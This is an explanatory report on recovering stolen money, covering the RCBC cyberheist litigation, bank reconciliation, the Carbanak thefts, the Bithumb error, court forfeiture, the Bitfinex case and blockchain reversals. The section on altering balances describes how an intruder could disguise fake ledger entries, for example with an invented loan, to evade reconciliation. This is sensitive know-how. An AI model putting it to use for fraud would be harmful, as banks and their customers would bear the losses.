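The parties then spent four years arguing over whether the case belonged in New York. RCBC said that everything it did had taken place in the Philippines. In January 2023 Masley ruled against RCBC, partly because the stolen dollars had passed through its accounts at New York banks, and told the parties to try mediation. RCBC appealed. It also said that the ruling was not a finding of liability (The Manila Times, 2023), which is correct because Masley had decided only that the case could continue.

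In February 2024 an appeal court dismissed three claims concerning conversion and let others proceed. Inquirer's *NY Court denies RCBC plea to change trial venue of cyberheist case* reports that in June 2024 RCBC lost its last attempt to move the case. *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) records that lawyers were questioning witnesses in November and December 2025. In April 2026 the New York Supreme Court was still dealing with disputes about evidence. It allowed RCBC to keep several documents sealed, partly because publishing them appeared to breach Philippine bank secrecy law. The remaining defendants include RCBC, two of its former executives, Philrem and Wong.

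The criminal investigation in Bangladesh has moved even more slowly. The central bank filed its complaint with the police in March 2016 without naming a suspect. On 25 November 2026 the CID failed for the hundredth time to deliver its report to the court, which gave it until 30 December.

In 2019, a Philippine court convicted the branch manager, Maia Deguito, of eight counts of money laundering. It sentenced her to between four and seven years in prison on each count and fined her $109 million, more than the entire theft. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC 1 billion pesos, or about $21 million. RCBC's fine is more than Bangladesh has recovered from the Philippines, but fines go to the authority that imposes them and do not repay the victim.

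### Whether the thieves succeeded

The thieves tried to take $951 million, and at most 7% of that is still missing, so the theft mostly failed by that measure. It looks like a success when measured against only the money that reached Manila, about 82% of which is missing.

The second measure is a better indicator of how reversible the payments were. The thieves never had the $850 million that the New York Fed blocked, so they did not really lose it. They spent about a year preparing and came away with as much as $66 million. The first measure also depends on the assumption that they could have used the blocked money. All 34 corrected orders directed money to RCBC, so if the New York Fed had paid them, more than $900 million would have arrived at the same bank. Distributing $81 million took about a week, and gambling with part of it took a month. Eleven times as much would have been far harder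 to move before somebody intervened.

The missing $66 million is an upper limit on what the thieves kept, since the casinos presumably won some of it and the people who moved the money probably took a share. US prosecutors have charged a North Korean programmer over the hack, but no reliable public figure exists for how much reached North Korea or anyone else who planned the theft.

The long weekend delayed the stop request by a day, but it does not fully explain why the theft succeeded. The payment to Sri Lanka left New York at about the same time, using the same stolen login, and all of it came back because the receiving bank questioned it. If Bangladesh Bank's account is right, RCBC also noticed something wrong before the weekend and blocked the accounts on the Friday evening. Had it kept that block in place, about $58 million would still have been in the four accounts when the stop request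 arrived, and the thieves would have had at most $23 million to take to the casinos.

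## Altering balances instead of sending payments

The Bangladesh Bank thieves needed other banks to send and receive the money. An intruder who gets into a bank's customer account system can enter a larger balance without involving other banks. The new balance is worth something only if the bank pays it out, and the bank can change the figure back as easily as the intruder changed it. This makes the attack less powerful than it looks, even though it seems to create money rather than move it.

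### How banks notice an invented balance

Banks use double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction changes at least two accounts by matching amounts. If a customer deposits £100 in cash, the bank records £100 more in its vault and £100 more that it owes the customer. If an intruder raises a customer's balance from £1,000 to £10,000 and changes nothing else, the bank appears to owe £9,000 more without having received anything, so its totals no longer match.

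Banks look for mismatches through reconciliation, which means comparing records that should agree. At the end of each day, a bank typically adds up its customers' balances and compares the sum with the total in its main accounts. It also checks its record of the money it holds at the central bank against the central bank's statement. The second check is harder for an intruder in the bank's computers to defeat, because the central bank keeps its record on its own computers.

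A more careful intruder can make the bank's own totals match by adding a second false entry.

| What the intruder enters | Do the bank's totals match? | What is likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger balance and nothing else | No | The daily reconciliation |
| A larger balance, and smaller balances for other customers | Yes | Customers who notice that money is missing |
| A larger balance, and a payment supposedly received from another bank | Yes | The other bank's records, or the central bank's |
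| A larger balance, and a loan to an invented borrower | Yes | Missing paperwork, or the first missed repayment |

An invented loan may go undetected longest, because a genuine loan produces the same pair of ledger entries. The intruder might have weeks before anyone asks why the borrower has made no payments.

Even then, the intruder has to get the money out before somebody finds the false entry. If they send £1 million of invented balance to an account at another bank, the first bank has to pay the second £1 million from its real reserves. The intruder therefore can't take more than the bank can pay. Someone who types in £1 trillion at a bank with £5 billion of reserves can withdraw at most £5 billion, and the bank would almost certainly notice well before that.

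### The Carbanak thefts

From late 2013, a criminal group known as Carbanak, after the malware it used, broke into banks by emailing infected attachments to their staff. Many of the banks were in Russia and eastern Europe. The group typically spent two to four months inside a bank before taking money, and recorded employees' screens to learn how they worked. *Carbanak APT* (2015), a report by Kaspersky, a security company that investigated the thefts, found that the group created fake transactions in a bank's database after the stage at which the bank verified transactions.

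Visa's *Alert CARBANAK* gives an example in which the group raised an account's balance from $1,000 to $10,000 and transferred the extra $9,000. The account holder still had $1,000 and had no reason to complain, so the bank bore the loss. In other cases the group created new accounts with high balances, according to *The Great Bank Robbery*, a summary on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist. Accomplices then collected the money, often from cash machines.

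The group also stole cash without altering any balance. It instructed cash machines to pay out at set times, when accomplices were waiting beside them, and one bank lost about $7.3 million this way. A bank that discovered a false balance could correct the account in seconds, but the correction did not recover notes that an accomplice had already carried off.

The group could have entered any figure, but it took between $2.5 million and about $10 million from each bank. Kaspersky suggests that this may have been the most the group's accomplices could handle. The group may also have wanted to stay within the amount that banks set aside for fraud, so that the banks would not investigate fully. Either explanation implies that the difficulty of cashing out limited the thefts more than access to the ledger did.

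The widely quoted total of $1 billion is probably too high for the period up to early 2015. Securelist counts up to 100 targets and says the group extracted money from at least half of the financial institutions. Even if all 100 had each lost the maximum of about $10 million, the total would have been about $1 billion, and with 50 victims it would have been about $500 million at most. Two other security companies, Group-IB and Fox-IT, described the same group in December 2014 and reported much smaller losses.

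Later thefts added to the total. When Spanish police arrested the group's alleged leader in 2018, the European Banking Federation's *EBF helps global police probe into 'Carbanak' bank robberies* (2018) put cumulative losses at over €1 billion. None of these totals separates altered balances from the group's other methods. The federation also says the criminals laundered their profits through cryptocurrency and used prepaid cards linked to the cryptocurrency to buy luxury cars and houses. Europol's *Carbanak / Cobalt*, a diagram of the scheme, also shows the group converting the stolen money into cryptocurrency, so the group did not leave its gains as balances in the banks it had robbed.

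Another group, Metel, used a variation of the method. Its members drove around Russian cities at night, emptying cash machines that belonged to different banks. Securelist's *APT-style bank robberies increase with Metel, GCMAN and Carbanak 2.0 attacks* explains that the group's software automatically returned the money to the account after each withdrawal, so the balance did not fall. The bank that owned the machine would still have known that its cash was gone and would normally have claimed the money from the customer's bank, but by then the group had the notes.

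### Restoring a true record

A bank that finds false entries can restore a backup from before the intrusion and re-enter the genuine transactions made since. If the money hasn't left the bank, this doesn't require another bank's consent, as a payment recall would. Deciding which backup to trust is hard, because if an intruder has been inside for three months, last week's copy may contain false entries too.

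Records kept elsewhere can help settle this. If Bank A's ledger contains a £1 million payment from Bank B on Tuesday, both Bank B and the system that carried the payment should have a record of it. Customers have statements, and employers know what they paid their staff. Many American banks also take part in Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which they store an encrypted copy of customers' account records every night in a vault separate from their own networks.

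Restoring the record is harder once somebody has traded with a false balance. If an intruder uses invented money to buy shares, the seller has done nothing wrong and may already have spent the proceeds. Stock exchanges can cancel some of these trades under rules on "clearly erroneous" transactions, which generally apply when the price was far from the market price. After US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below their earlier level.

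The rules for cancelling trades don't exist to protect whoever made the mistake. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, and Knight had to honour the rest. If an intruder traded at ordinary prices, an exchange would probably not cancel the trades, although the victim could still pursue the proceeds.

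### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

On 6 February 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb accidentally credited its customers with far more bitcoin than it held. It had meant to distribute 620,000 won, about $420, in prizes, but an employee entered the wrong unit and 249 customers received a total of 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $41 billion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) reports that one customer received 50,000 bitcoin and that the total on Bithumb's ledger rose from about 46,000 to roughly 665,000.

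No bitcoin moved on the blockchain. Like most exchanges, Bithumb keeps its customers' coins in its own wallets and records their trades in an internal ledger. The new balances were therefore claims on Bithumb, which it could remove without changing the blockchain. It noticed the error after about 20 minutes and suspended trading and withdrawals 15 minutes later. *Bithumb promises payback to users hit by system mishap* (Yoon, 2026) reports that the exchange took back 618,212 of the bitcoin, or 99.7%, before anyone had sold or transferred them.

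Customers had sold or transferred the other 1,788 bitcoin. Bithumb recovered 93% of these within days, leaving about 126 outstanding. By 10 March only seven remained, according to the Turkish news report *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti*. Bithumb then sued four customers who had sold the bitcoin and refused to return the money, seeking about 714 million won in total. In August a Seoul court ordered one of them to repay 194 million won (about $140,000) for unjust enrichment. By early November Bithumb had won three of the four cases, and the largest, for about 500 million won, was still open, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

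The error also harmed customers who had received nothing. The sudden sales briefly pushed bitcoin's price on Bithumb about 17% below the wider market. Other customers sold in a panic, and 30 had their holdings forcibly liquidated. Bithumb paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026). This was more than three times what it was trying to recover in court.

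Customers who had cashed out did not necessarily profit either. *Bithumb's Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges* (Jin, 2026) quotes the head of South Korea's financial supervisor, who said these customers had to return the original assets and called their position "catastrophic" because the price had since risen.

Bithumb managed to undo its error, but a deliberate attack might be harder to undo. The recipients were customers it could contact and sue, and none of them had prepared for a windfall. An intruder could have arranged withdrawals in advance, and might have chosen an amount small enough that nobody would notice within 20 minutes. An intruder could not have taken 620,000 bitcoin, because Bithumb did not have them, but the roughly 46,000 on its ledger before the error were worth about $3 billion at the time.

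More frequent reconciliation would make this harder. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of South Korea's five major exchanges compared their ledgers with their wallets every 24 hours. The commission decided to require a comparison every five minutes and an automatic halt if the mismatch is large. The exchange Upbit was already checking every five minutes, according to The Investor's *Probe to focus on internal controls after misallocation of 620,000 bitcoins*. The inspections found that all the exchanges held at least as much cryptocurrency as their books showed, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

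### If an intruder corrupts every copy

Reconciliation and backups both depend on some record that the intruder can't alter. Suppose an intruder could alter a bank's ledger, its backups and the records of every institution the bank deals with.

To become rich, the intruder would have to make all these records agree. If they invented a £1 billion payment from Bank B to their own account at Bank A, they would also have to reduce Bank B's reserves at the central bank and attribute the payment to one of Bank B's customers. That customer may have a paper statement and an accountant who remembers the old balance. Each false entry requires others, and a single reliable copy of the records could expose them. But an intruder who wants only to cause damage doesn't need the records to agree, and can scramble balances at random, leaving the banks to dispute which are correct.

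Offline copies make even this destruction harder to complete. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk and destroyed almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the computer holding it before the attack. Maersk used that copy to rebuild the system.

If no reliable copy survived, the intruder's £1 billion would probably still be worth very little. Banks that could not tell genuine balances from false ones would have to stop paying, and the government might close them while officials reconstructed the accounts from payslips, tax returns and other records people had kept. Meanwhile, shops and suppliers would have little reason to accept transfers from the affected banks. Officials might accept a claim for £2,000 with little evidence, but they would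 surely ask where £1 billion came from, and the intruder would have no honest explanation.

An intruder could still profit by spending the money before anyone noticed, betting in advance on a fall in bank shares, or demanding a ransom for an undamaged copy of the records. But a bet pays out only if markets and banks still work well enough to settle it, and a ransom can be paid only if the victim still has something of value to send. An intruder who wants to get rich therefore has good reason to leave most of the records intact and keep the false entries small. Corrupting every copy makes more sense for an attacker who wants to harm a country or its banks and does not need the money.

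## How courts freeze, seize and return stolen assets

A bank can delete a false entry in its own ledger, but once stolen money has reached another company's ledger or a blockchain address with an unknown owner, the victim often needs a court. The table gives the usual legal stages with rough timings. Details differ between countries, and a victim who sues privately may recover an asset without the state seizing or forfeiting it.

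| Stage | What it achieves | What it usually requires | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Links an asset to the theft | Records that connect the transfers | Hours to years |
| Freezing order | Stops the holder from moving the asset | An arguable claim and a real risk that the asset will disappear | Hours or days |
| Seizure | Puts the asset in official custody | In the US, probable cause to link it to a crime | Days, if officials can reach the asset |
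| Forfeiture | Ends the holder's claim and passes the asset to the state | A conviction, or proof that a link to crime is more likely than not | Months if nobody objects, often years otherwise |
| Return | Gives the victim the asset or a share of it | Proof of ownership or loss | Months or years more |

### From tracing to return

Tracing means showing that something a person holds now came from what the victim lost, even if it has changed form. If a thief buys a bitcoin with £60,000 of stolen money, the victim can generally claim the bitcoin. Anyone can follow a coin across a public blockchain, but it is harder to prove which coins came from the victim once a thief has mixed them with other people's. In 2024 an English court rejected a fraud victim's claim against a Thai exchange because his expert could not reliably show that his stablecoins were among those that had reached the exchange.

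An English judge can make a freezing order on the day the victim applies, without warning the holder, who might otherwise move the money. The victim normally has to promise to pay for any loss the order wrongly causes, which could be expensive if the order freezes an honest company's accounts.

A seizure can come too late if the company holding the asset is failing. On 10 November 2022, a US judge issued warrants to seize all the funds in certain accounts at BlockFi, a cryptocurrency lender. BlockFi suspended its platform the same day because the exchange FTX had collapsed. The government served the warrants on 16 November, and BlockFi filed for bankruptcy on 28 November, so the dispute over the accounts reached the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey.

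Official custody isn't perfectly safe either. *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a former British law enforcement officer went to prison for stealing 50 seized bitcoin.

Forfeiture can follow a criminal conviction, but many countries also allow civil forfeiture, in which the state makes a claim against the property itself without having to convict anyone. Owners have little time to object, and one Justice Department (2025) notice gave them 35 days from the date it was sent. Someone who misses the deadline can lose the right to defend the property in court. They can still ask the department for a share through a petition for remission, which the department can grant or deny at its discretion.

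Returning the assets can take longest. In 2018, London's Metropolitan Police seized devices that gave access to more than 61,000 bitcoin, which a fraudster had bought with money from investors in China. She pleaded guilty to money laundering and received a prison sentence in November 2025. But The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026) reports that in October 2026, eight years after the seizure, the High Court had still not decided who owned the coins.

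About 16,000 victims have joined that case. They have to show that they own part of the bitcoin, not just that the fraudsters owe them money. The difference could be worth billions of pounds, since an owner benefits from the rise in bitcoin's price, while someone who is owed money may get back only the original investment with interest. The UK government could keep much of what the victims fail to claim.

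Some claims are much simpler, as in *Default Judgment and Decree of Forfeiture*, where a US court ordered the government to return listed coins from a seized exchange account to a claimant after a settlement.

### Orders against unknown persons

A victim who doesn't know the thief's name can still sue. English courts accept claims against "persons unknown", whom the victim describes by what they did, such as controlling a particular blockchain address on a particular day. The court can let the victim deliver the papers by email, or by sending the thief's address a token that links to them.

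A freezing order is useful mainly because it also binds companies that hold the thief's assets, since the thief may well ignore it. An exchange that knows about the order and lets the thief withdraw the money anyway risks punishment for contempt of court. In 2019 hackers locked the computers of a Canadian insurance company. The company's own insurer paid the hackers 109.25 bitcoin, then worth about $950,000, for software to unlock the computers. Investigators traced 96 of the coins to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex, and an English judge ordered those coins frozen, although nobody had identified the hackers.

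Exchanges can challenge these orders. The law firm Reed Smith, which represented the exchange Bybit, describes an anonymous person's claim from April 2023. Five months later a judge gave judgment against several groups of unknown persons and ordered a Bybit company to hand over assets. In February 2026 another judge set aside the parts of that order that affected the exchange and dismissed the claim against it. The claimant presumably still has a judgment against the unknown persons, who are much harder to collect from.

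In a US civil forfeiture case, the property is the defendant, so the case is named after it. In *United States v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government sought 145 accounts containing funds linked to alleged North Korean hacks of exchanges. The judge ordered their forfeiture by default, which a court can do when nobody defends the case. To object, a hacker would have had to come forward and explain where the money came from. US courts can also reject a claim from someone who is staying abroad to avoid prosecution.

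A court can take a stolen asset from a thief who is never found, as long as it has power over the company that holds the asset. That power usually stops at the country's border, as it did with the Dhaka court's order against RCBC.

### When an innocent recipient can keep stolen money

A victim may trace the money to a recipient who is easy to find and still fail to recover it. The law often protects people who received stolen money honestly and gave something of value for it.

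Suppose a thief spends a stolen £30,000 on a car. A dealer who had no reason to suspect the theft can keep the money, and the victim can claim the car instead. If the thief gives the £30,000 to his sister, she must generally return whatever is left, even if she is honest, because she paid nothing for it. She may have a defence for the part she spent in good faith on something she would not otherwise have bought.

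In 1991 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the Playboy Club in London had to repay about £150,000, its net winnings from money that a solicitor had stolen from his firm and gambled there. The club had acted honestly, but the judges held that accepting his bets did not count as giving value for the money. British law has since made gambling contracts enforceable, so a casino might have a stronger defence today.

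The law can treat stolen cryptocurrency like a stolen car, which the owner can usually reclaim from an honest buyer, or like stolen cash, which the owner cannot. In the United States, Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which its drafters added in 2022 and most states have adopted, treats coins more like cash. It applies to "controllable electronic records", a category that includes bitcoin. Much like the UNIDROIT rule, it lets buyers take a coin free of other people's property claims if they obtain control of it, give value, act in good faith and have no notice of anyone else's claim.

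If a thief sells a stolen bitcoin at the market price to a buyer who meets these conditions, the buyer keeps the coin and the victim can pursue only the thief and the proceeds. Someone who buys the coin in a car park for a quarter of the market price would struggle to show good faith. Buyers can also defeat a US government forfeiture claim if they had no reason to suspect that the property was connected to a crime.

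The UK's 2025 Act has no similar rule. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Act helps owners seek remedies for theft and leaves the courts room to develop the law. Until they do, an English court might make an innocent buyer return a coin that the buyer could have kept in California.

### The Bitfinex theft

In August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein broke into Bitfinex's network and authorised more than 2,000 transfers to a wallet he controlled. The Justice Department's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency* puts the total at 119,754 bitcoin, although other accounts give 119,756. The coins were worth about $71 million at the time, according to Fortune (2022).

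Lichtenstein deleted log files that could have exposed him, but the transfers remained permanently recorded on the blockchain. He and his wife, Heather Morgan, laundered some of the stolen bitcoin through criminal marketplaces, exchanges and mixers (services that pool many users' coins to hide who paid whom). They also exchanged some of the money for gold coins. About 80% of the stolen bitcoin never left the original wallet.

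Investigators got a search warrant for Lichtenstein's cloud storage and found an encrypted file there. They decrypted it and found a list of addresses with the matching private keys, which allowed them to transfer about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, to the government. The IRS's *Two arrested for alleged conspiracy to launder $4.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency* (2022) announced the seizure and the couple's arrest on 8 February 2022, five and a half years after the theft. If Lichtenstein had kept the keys only on a piece of paper that nobody found, the government might have traced every coin in the wallet without being able to take any of them.

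It was too late to charge Lichtenstein with the hack itself, so he and Morgan pleaded guilty to offences that included conspiracy to launder money. The court sentenced him to five years in prison and her to 18 months. He left prison early, in January 2026.

Deciding who should get the coins has been harder than seizing them, partly because of how Bitfinex handled the loss. It cut every customer's account by about 36%, including accounts Lichtenstein had not touched. According to *United States v. Lichtenstein* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, customers received one token for each dollar they lost. They could sell the tokens, redeem them for a dollar each or exchange them for shares in Bitfinex's parent company. Those who chose shares also got a right to up to a dollar per token from any stolen funds recovered.

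Customers who redeemed the tokens recovered the 2016 value of their losses but missed the later rise in bitcoin's price. By early 2025, the government valued the assets at stake at more than $10 billion, according to a March opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Some customers therefore want the coins themselves and argue that Bitfinex never fully compensated them.

The government at first proposed returning the contents of the original wallet to Bitfinex. It dropped this proposal in February 2025, although some news outlets still reported in March that Bitfinex would get about $9 billion back. On 4 April Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly awarded Bitfinex $0 in restitution, the compensation a court orders as part of a criminal sentence. She found the competing claims too complicated to resolve at that stage and sent them all to a separate forfeiture proceeding.

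The charges also complicated restitution. In its notice to account holders, *2016 Bitfinex Hack*, the Justice Department said it did not consider them legally "victims", because the couple's convictions were for offences committed after the theft. In the forfeiture proceeding, claimants instead have to show a stronger legal interest in particular coins than Lichtenstein's. A customer must prove that their own coins were among those he stole, and may need Bitfinex's records to do it.

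Bitfinex may get most of the money even if every customer wins. The claims listed in the April ruling total about 4,270 bitcoin, less than 5% of the original wallet. Bitfinex's expert traced about 109,700 of the forfeited bitcoin to wallets that the exchange controlled at the time of the hack. If he is right, the government has almost 92% of what Lichtenstein took. The April ruling did not decide who owned any of the bitcoin.

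### A claim to $225 million in stablecoins

In June 2025 the US government filed a civil forfeiture claim to more than $225.3 million in USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether. The Justice Department's *United States Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against $225M in Funds* describes the money as the proceeds of fake cryptocurrency investments, with more than 400 suspected victims. The launderers allegedly made hundreds of thousands of transactions to hide the money's source.

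The department thanked Tether for its "proactive assistance" but did not describe it. Some stablecoin issuers can block an address, cancel the tokens there and issue new ones to the authorities. The government can then take the money without the thief's private keys, which it had to find in the Bitfinex case.

A court can order an issuer, a bank or an exchange to act and punish the company if it refuses. When bitcoin is in a thief's own wallet, the court can only pressure whoever may have the key, as in the case of the 2,323 missing bitcoin.

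Dealing with an issuer can also save years. In November 2026 the US government filed a claim to $1.1 billion of USDC, another stablecoin, less than four weeks after thieves stole the funds behind it from the exchange Binance, according to Townhall's *DOJ Moves to Seize $1.1 Billion in Crypto* (2026).

Governments sometimes obtain native coins without the accused person's help. In October 2025 the United States filed its largest forfeiture claim, for more than 127,000 bitcoin worth about $15 billion. Prosecutors link the coins to Chen Zhi, the founder of a Cambodian conglomerate, whom they accuse of running investment scams with forced labour. Cioffi (2026) explains in *Byteing Back* that Chen's later extradition to China did not stop the case, because the claim is against the bitcoin and the US government already has custody of it.

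Chen denies the charges and claims the coins. He also wants the government to reveal how it got them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*. Other claimants have joined the dispute, which has produced hundreds of court filings. A federal judge still has to decide who owns the coins.

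## Why cryptocurrency transfers are final, and the cases where they were undone

No company runs a native coin's ledger, so the US government could take the coins stolen from Bitfinex only because it found the thief's keys. But people choose which software a network's computers run, and a few times they have agreed to run software that blocked a thief or took the coins back.

### How a bitcoin transfer becomes final

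A thief who copies a woman's private key can sign a transfer of her bitcoin to his own address. The signature is valid, so the network's computers accept the transfer into a queue. While it waits there, she can use her own copy of the key to sign a transfer of the same coins to a safe address. If she offers a higher fee than he did, the network will probably process hers instead. She usually has only minutes to do this.

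Computers called miners collect waiting transfers into a block. To add the block to the chain, a miner has to find a number that gives the block's digital fingerprint a rare form, which takes an enormous number of guesses. A miner succeeds about every ten minutes and earns new bitcoin and fees. The other miners check the block and start work on the next one.

Each block contains the previous block's fingerprint, so anyone removing the thief's transfer would have to redo the guessing for its block and every block added since. The network follows whichever valid chain took the most work, so the altered chain would also have to overtake the original, which other miners would keep extending. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, describes the result in *Bitcoin* as a record that nobody can change without redoing that work.

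Nakamoto also calculates an attacker's odds of overtaking the chain, in a section of the paper that HackerNoon reproduces. He compares the attacker to a gambler who starts in debt and keeps betting to try to break even. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power and everyone else has a larger share *p*, the chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*z*</sup>, which falls exponentially as *z* grows. For an attacker with 10% of the power, *q*/*p* is one ninth, so each extra block divides the chance by nine.

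Many recipients of large payments wait for six blocks, which takes about an hour. An attacker who gets lucky during that hour may be fewer than six blocks behind. Nakamoto's method accounts for this and gives an attacker with 10% of the computing power about a 0.024% chance of success, or roughly 1 in 4,100. The method assumes that honest miners find blocks at exactly their average speed. Without that simplification, the chance is about 0.06%. An attacker with more than half of the computing power will eventually catch up.

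Nakamoto had in mind a cheat who tries to take back a payment, but a theft victim trying to rewrite the chain would face the same odds. In May 2019 thieves took about 7,000 bitcoin from the exchange Binance. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, publicly considered paying miners to rebuild the chain without the theft. He dropped the idea within hours, partly because it could have damaged Bitcoin's credibility and split its users.

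In 2022, the Ethereum network replaced miners with validators, who lock up its coin, ether, as a deposit and vote on blocks. A block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes. Reversing it would require validators with at least a third of the deposited ether to break the rules, and they would lose their deposits.

### The agreement behind finality

These calculations assume that everyone's software follows the same rules. If enough people switch to software with different rules, they can reject a valid transfer or accept one that the keyholder never signed. In August 2010 someone used a bug to create about 184 billion bitcoin, although the total was meant to stay below 21 million. Nakamoto released corrected software within hours, and miners used it to build a longer chain that left out the false coins and replaced roughly 50 blocks. Hardly anyone objected, because Bitcoin was still small.

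A rollback erases every transfer after a certain point, including legitimate ones. A network can also make a narrower change that moves particular coins and leaves all other balances alone, or its validators can refuse to process a thief's transfers.

### The DAO fork

In the spring of 2016 investors put about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. On 17 June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth around $60 million, by withdrawing the same money repeatedly. This was possible because the program paid out withdrawals before it reduced the investor's balance.

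The fund's rules required the ether to stay in a separate part of the program for several weeks before the attacker could withdraw it, and this delay helped the victims. Ethereum's developers first planned to have miners reject any transfer of the money, but dropped the plan when researchers showed that this would let attackers overload the network.

On 20 July most miners switched to software that moved about 12 million ether, including the stolen coins, into a refund program. The program let investors exchange 100 of the fund's tokens for one ether. An informal vote had gone about 87% in favour, but holders of only around 5% of all ether had taken part. The change was a hard fork, meaning computers running the old software would not accept the new chain. It erased no earlier blocks and reversed no unrelated payments, although people often call it a rollback.

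Some miners and users refused to switch. They argued that investors had agreed to be bound by the program's code, including its flaw, and that a ledger people could edit after a theft was no better than a bank's. They carried on with the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic. Anyone who held ether before the split now had the same number of coins on both chains. The attacker lost the ether but still had about 3.6 million Ethereum Classic coins, which were worth several million dollars that summer.

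Ethereum Classic was easier to rewrite than the chain it had split from because it had far less computing power protecting it. In August 2020, attackers who had gained a majority of that power replaced thousands of blocks and took back payments they had already made, reportedly worth more than $5 million in the first attack.

### How Sui's validators took back $162 million

On 22 May 2025 a thief took more than $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on the Sui network. *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025) reports that many of Sui's validators began ignoring transfers from the thief's addresses, which trapped $162 million. The thief had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum.

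Ignoring the thief's transfers did not return anything, because only the thief had the keys. Cetus asked for an upgrade to get round this, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, organised a vote by validators. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to the coins that it and its supporters had staked, or locked up. Validators with more than half of the total stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes.

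Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and according to The Defiant less than 1% voted against. The vote was supposed to last up to a week but ended after two days. The upgrade let a chosen address make one transfer from each of the thief's two addresses, and the developers had specified both transfers in advance. The money went to a wallet that needed signatures from four of its six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec held two keys each.

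The foundation left its own stake out of the vote to remain neutral, but it was still involved in the recovery because it lent Cetus money for refunds and helped control the wallet. The loan and Cetus's own funds covered what the thief had moved off the network. In the terms used for bank payments, the victims got a reversal of $162 million and reimbursement for the rest.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

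In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service that gives people tradable tokens in return for ether they have staked. The thieves used stolen tokens as collateral to borrow other cryptocurrency from Aave, a lending program. LayerZero, the company whose software KelpDAO used to move tokens between networks, blamed North Korea.

The thieves left 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, at one address on Arbitrum, a network that processes transfers more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results on Ethereum. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can change the network's core programs immediately. At 11:26 p.m. New York time on 20 April, about two days after the theft, the council took the ether out of the thieves' reach. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had given the council information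 about the thieves' identity.

The council moved the ether to a holding address without the thieves' key. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council temporarily changed the program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, sent a message that appeared to come from the thieves' address to move the ether, and then restored the original program, all in a single operation.

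Griff Green, a council member, said the members debated the decision for countless hours. Nine voted in favour, which is the number of signatures the council needs, so the count does not show that the other three objected. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) nonetheless treats it as a sign of how divided they were.

Getting the ether to the victims was harder than taking it from the thieves. On 1 May lawyers served a notice forbidding Arbitrum's token holders to release it. Their clients held unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, and they argued that if North Korea stole the ether, the ether was North Korean property and they could collect it. Charlie Gerstein, one of the lawyers, posted the notice in the forum thread where the token holders were discussing the release.

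The token holders voted anyway, with 90.96% in favour, to release the ether to a relief fund for the theft's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) reports that the fund had already secured more than $300 million from other contributors. A judge let the voting process go ahead but, as The Defiant reports, did not decide whose claim was stronger. A court order would have been of little use to the creditors while the thieves had the only key, but it could be served on Arbitrum's council and token holders once they controlled the ether.

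### Arbitrum and Polygon after the Binance theft

Arbitrum's council acted faster in October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance across ten networks. The first suspicious transfers took place at about 8:05 p.m. UTC on 29 October. About four hours later, the council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's ARB tokens to a holding address.

The return has taken much longer. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the token holders' vote was due to end on 4 December and that Binance expected the transfer to take about 18 more days. By early December the vote had enough support to be valid, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). An Abu Dhabi court order could delay the transfer further. Binance has offered to pay any legal costs the council members face, without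 limit, and to surrender the assets if a court decides they belong to someone else.

The Polygon network had no comparable council. Instead, the validators who produce its blocks added five addresses to a list of accounts whose transfers they would not process. One held coins from Binance, and four held coins that thieves had taken from Polymarket, a betting site. The five addresses held about 70.5 million POL, Polygon's native coin, worth $6.5 million.

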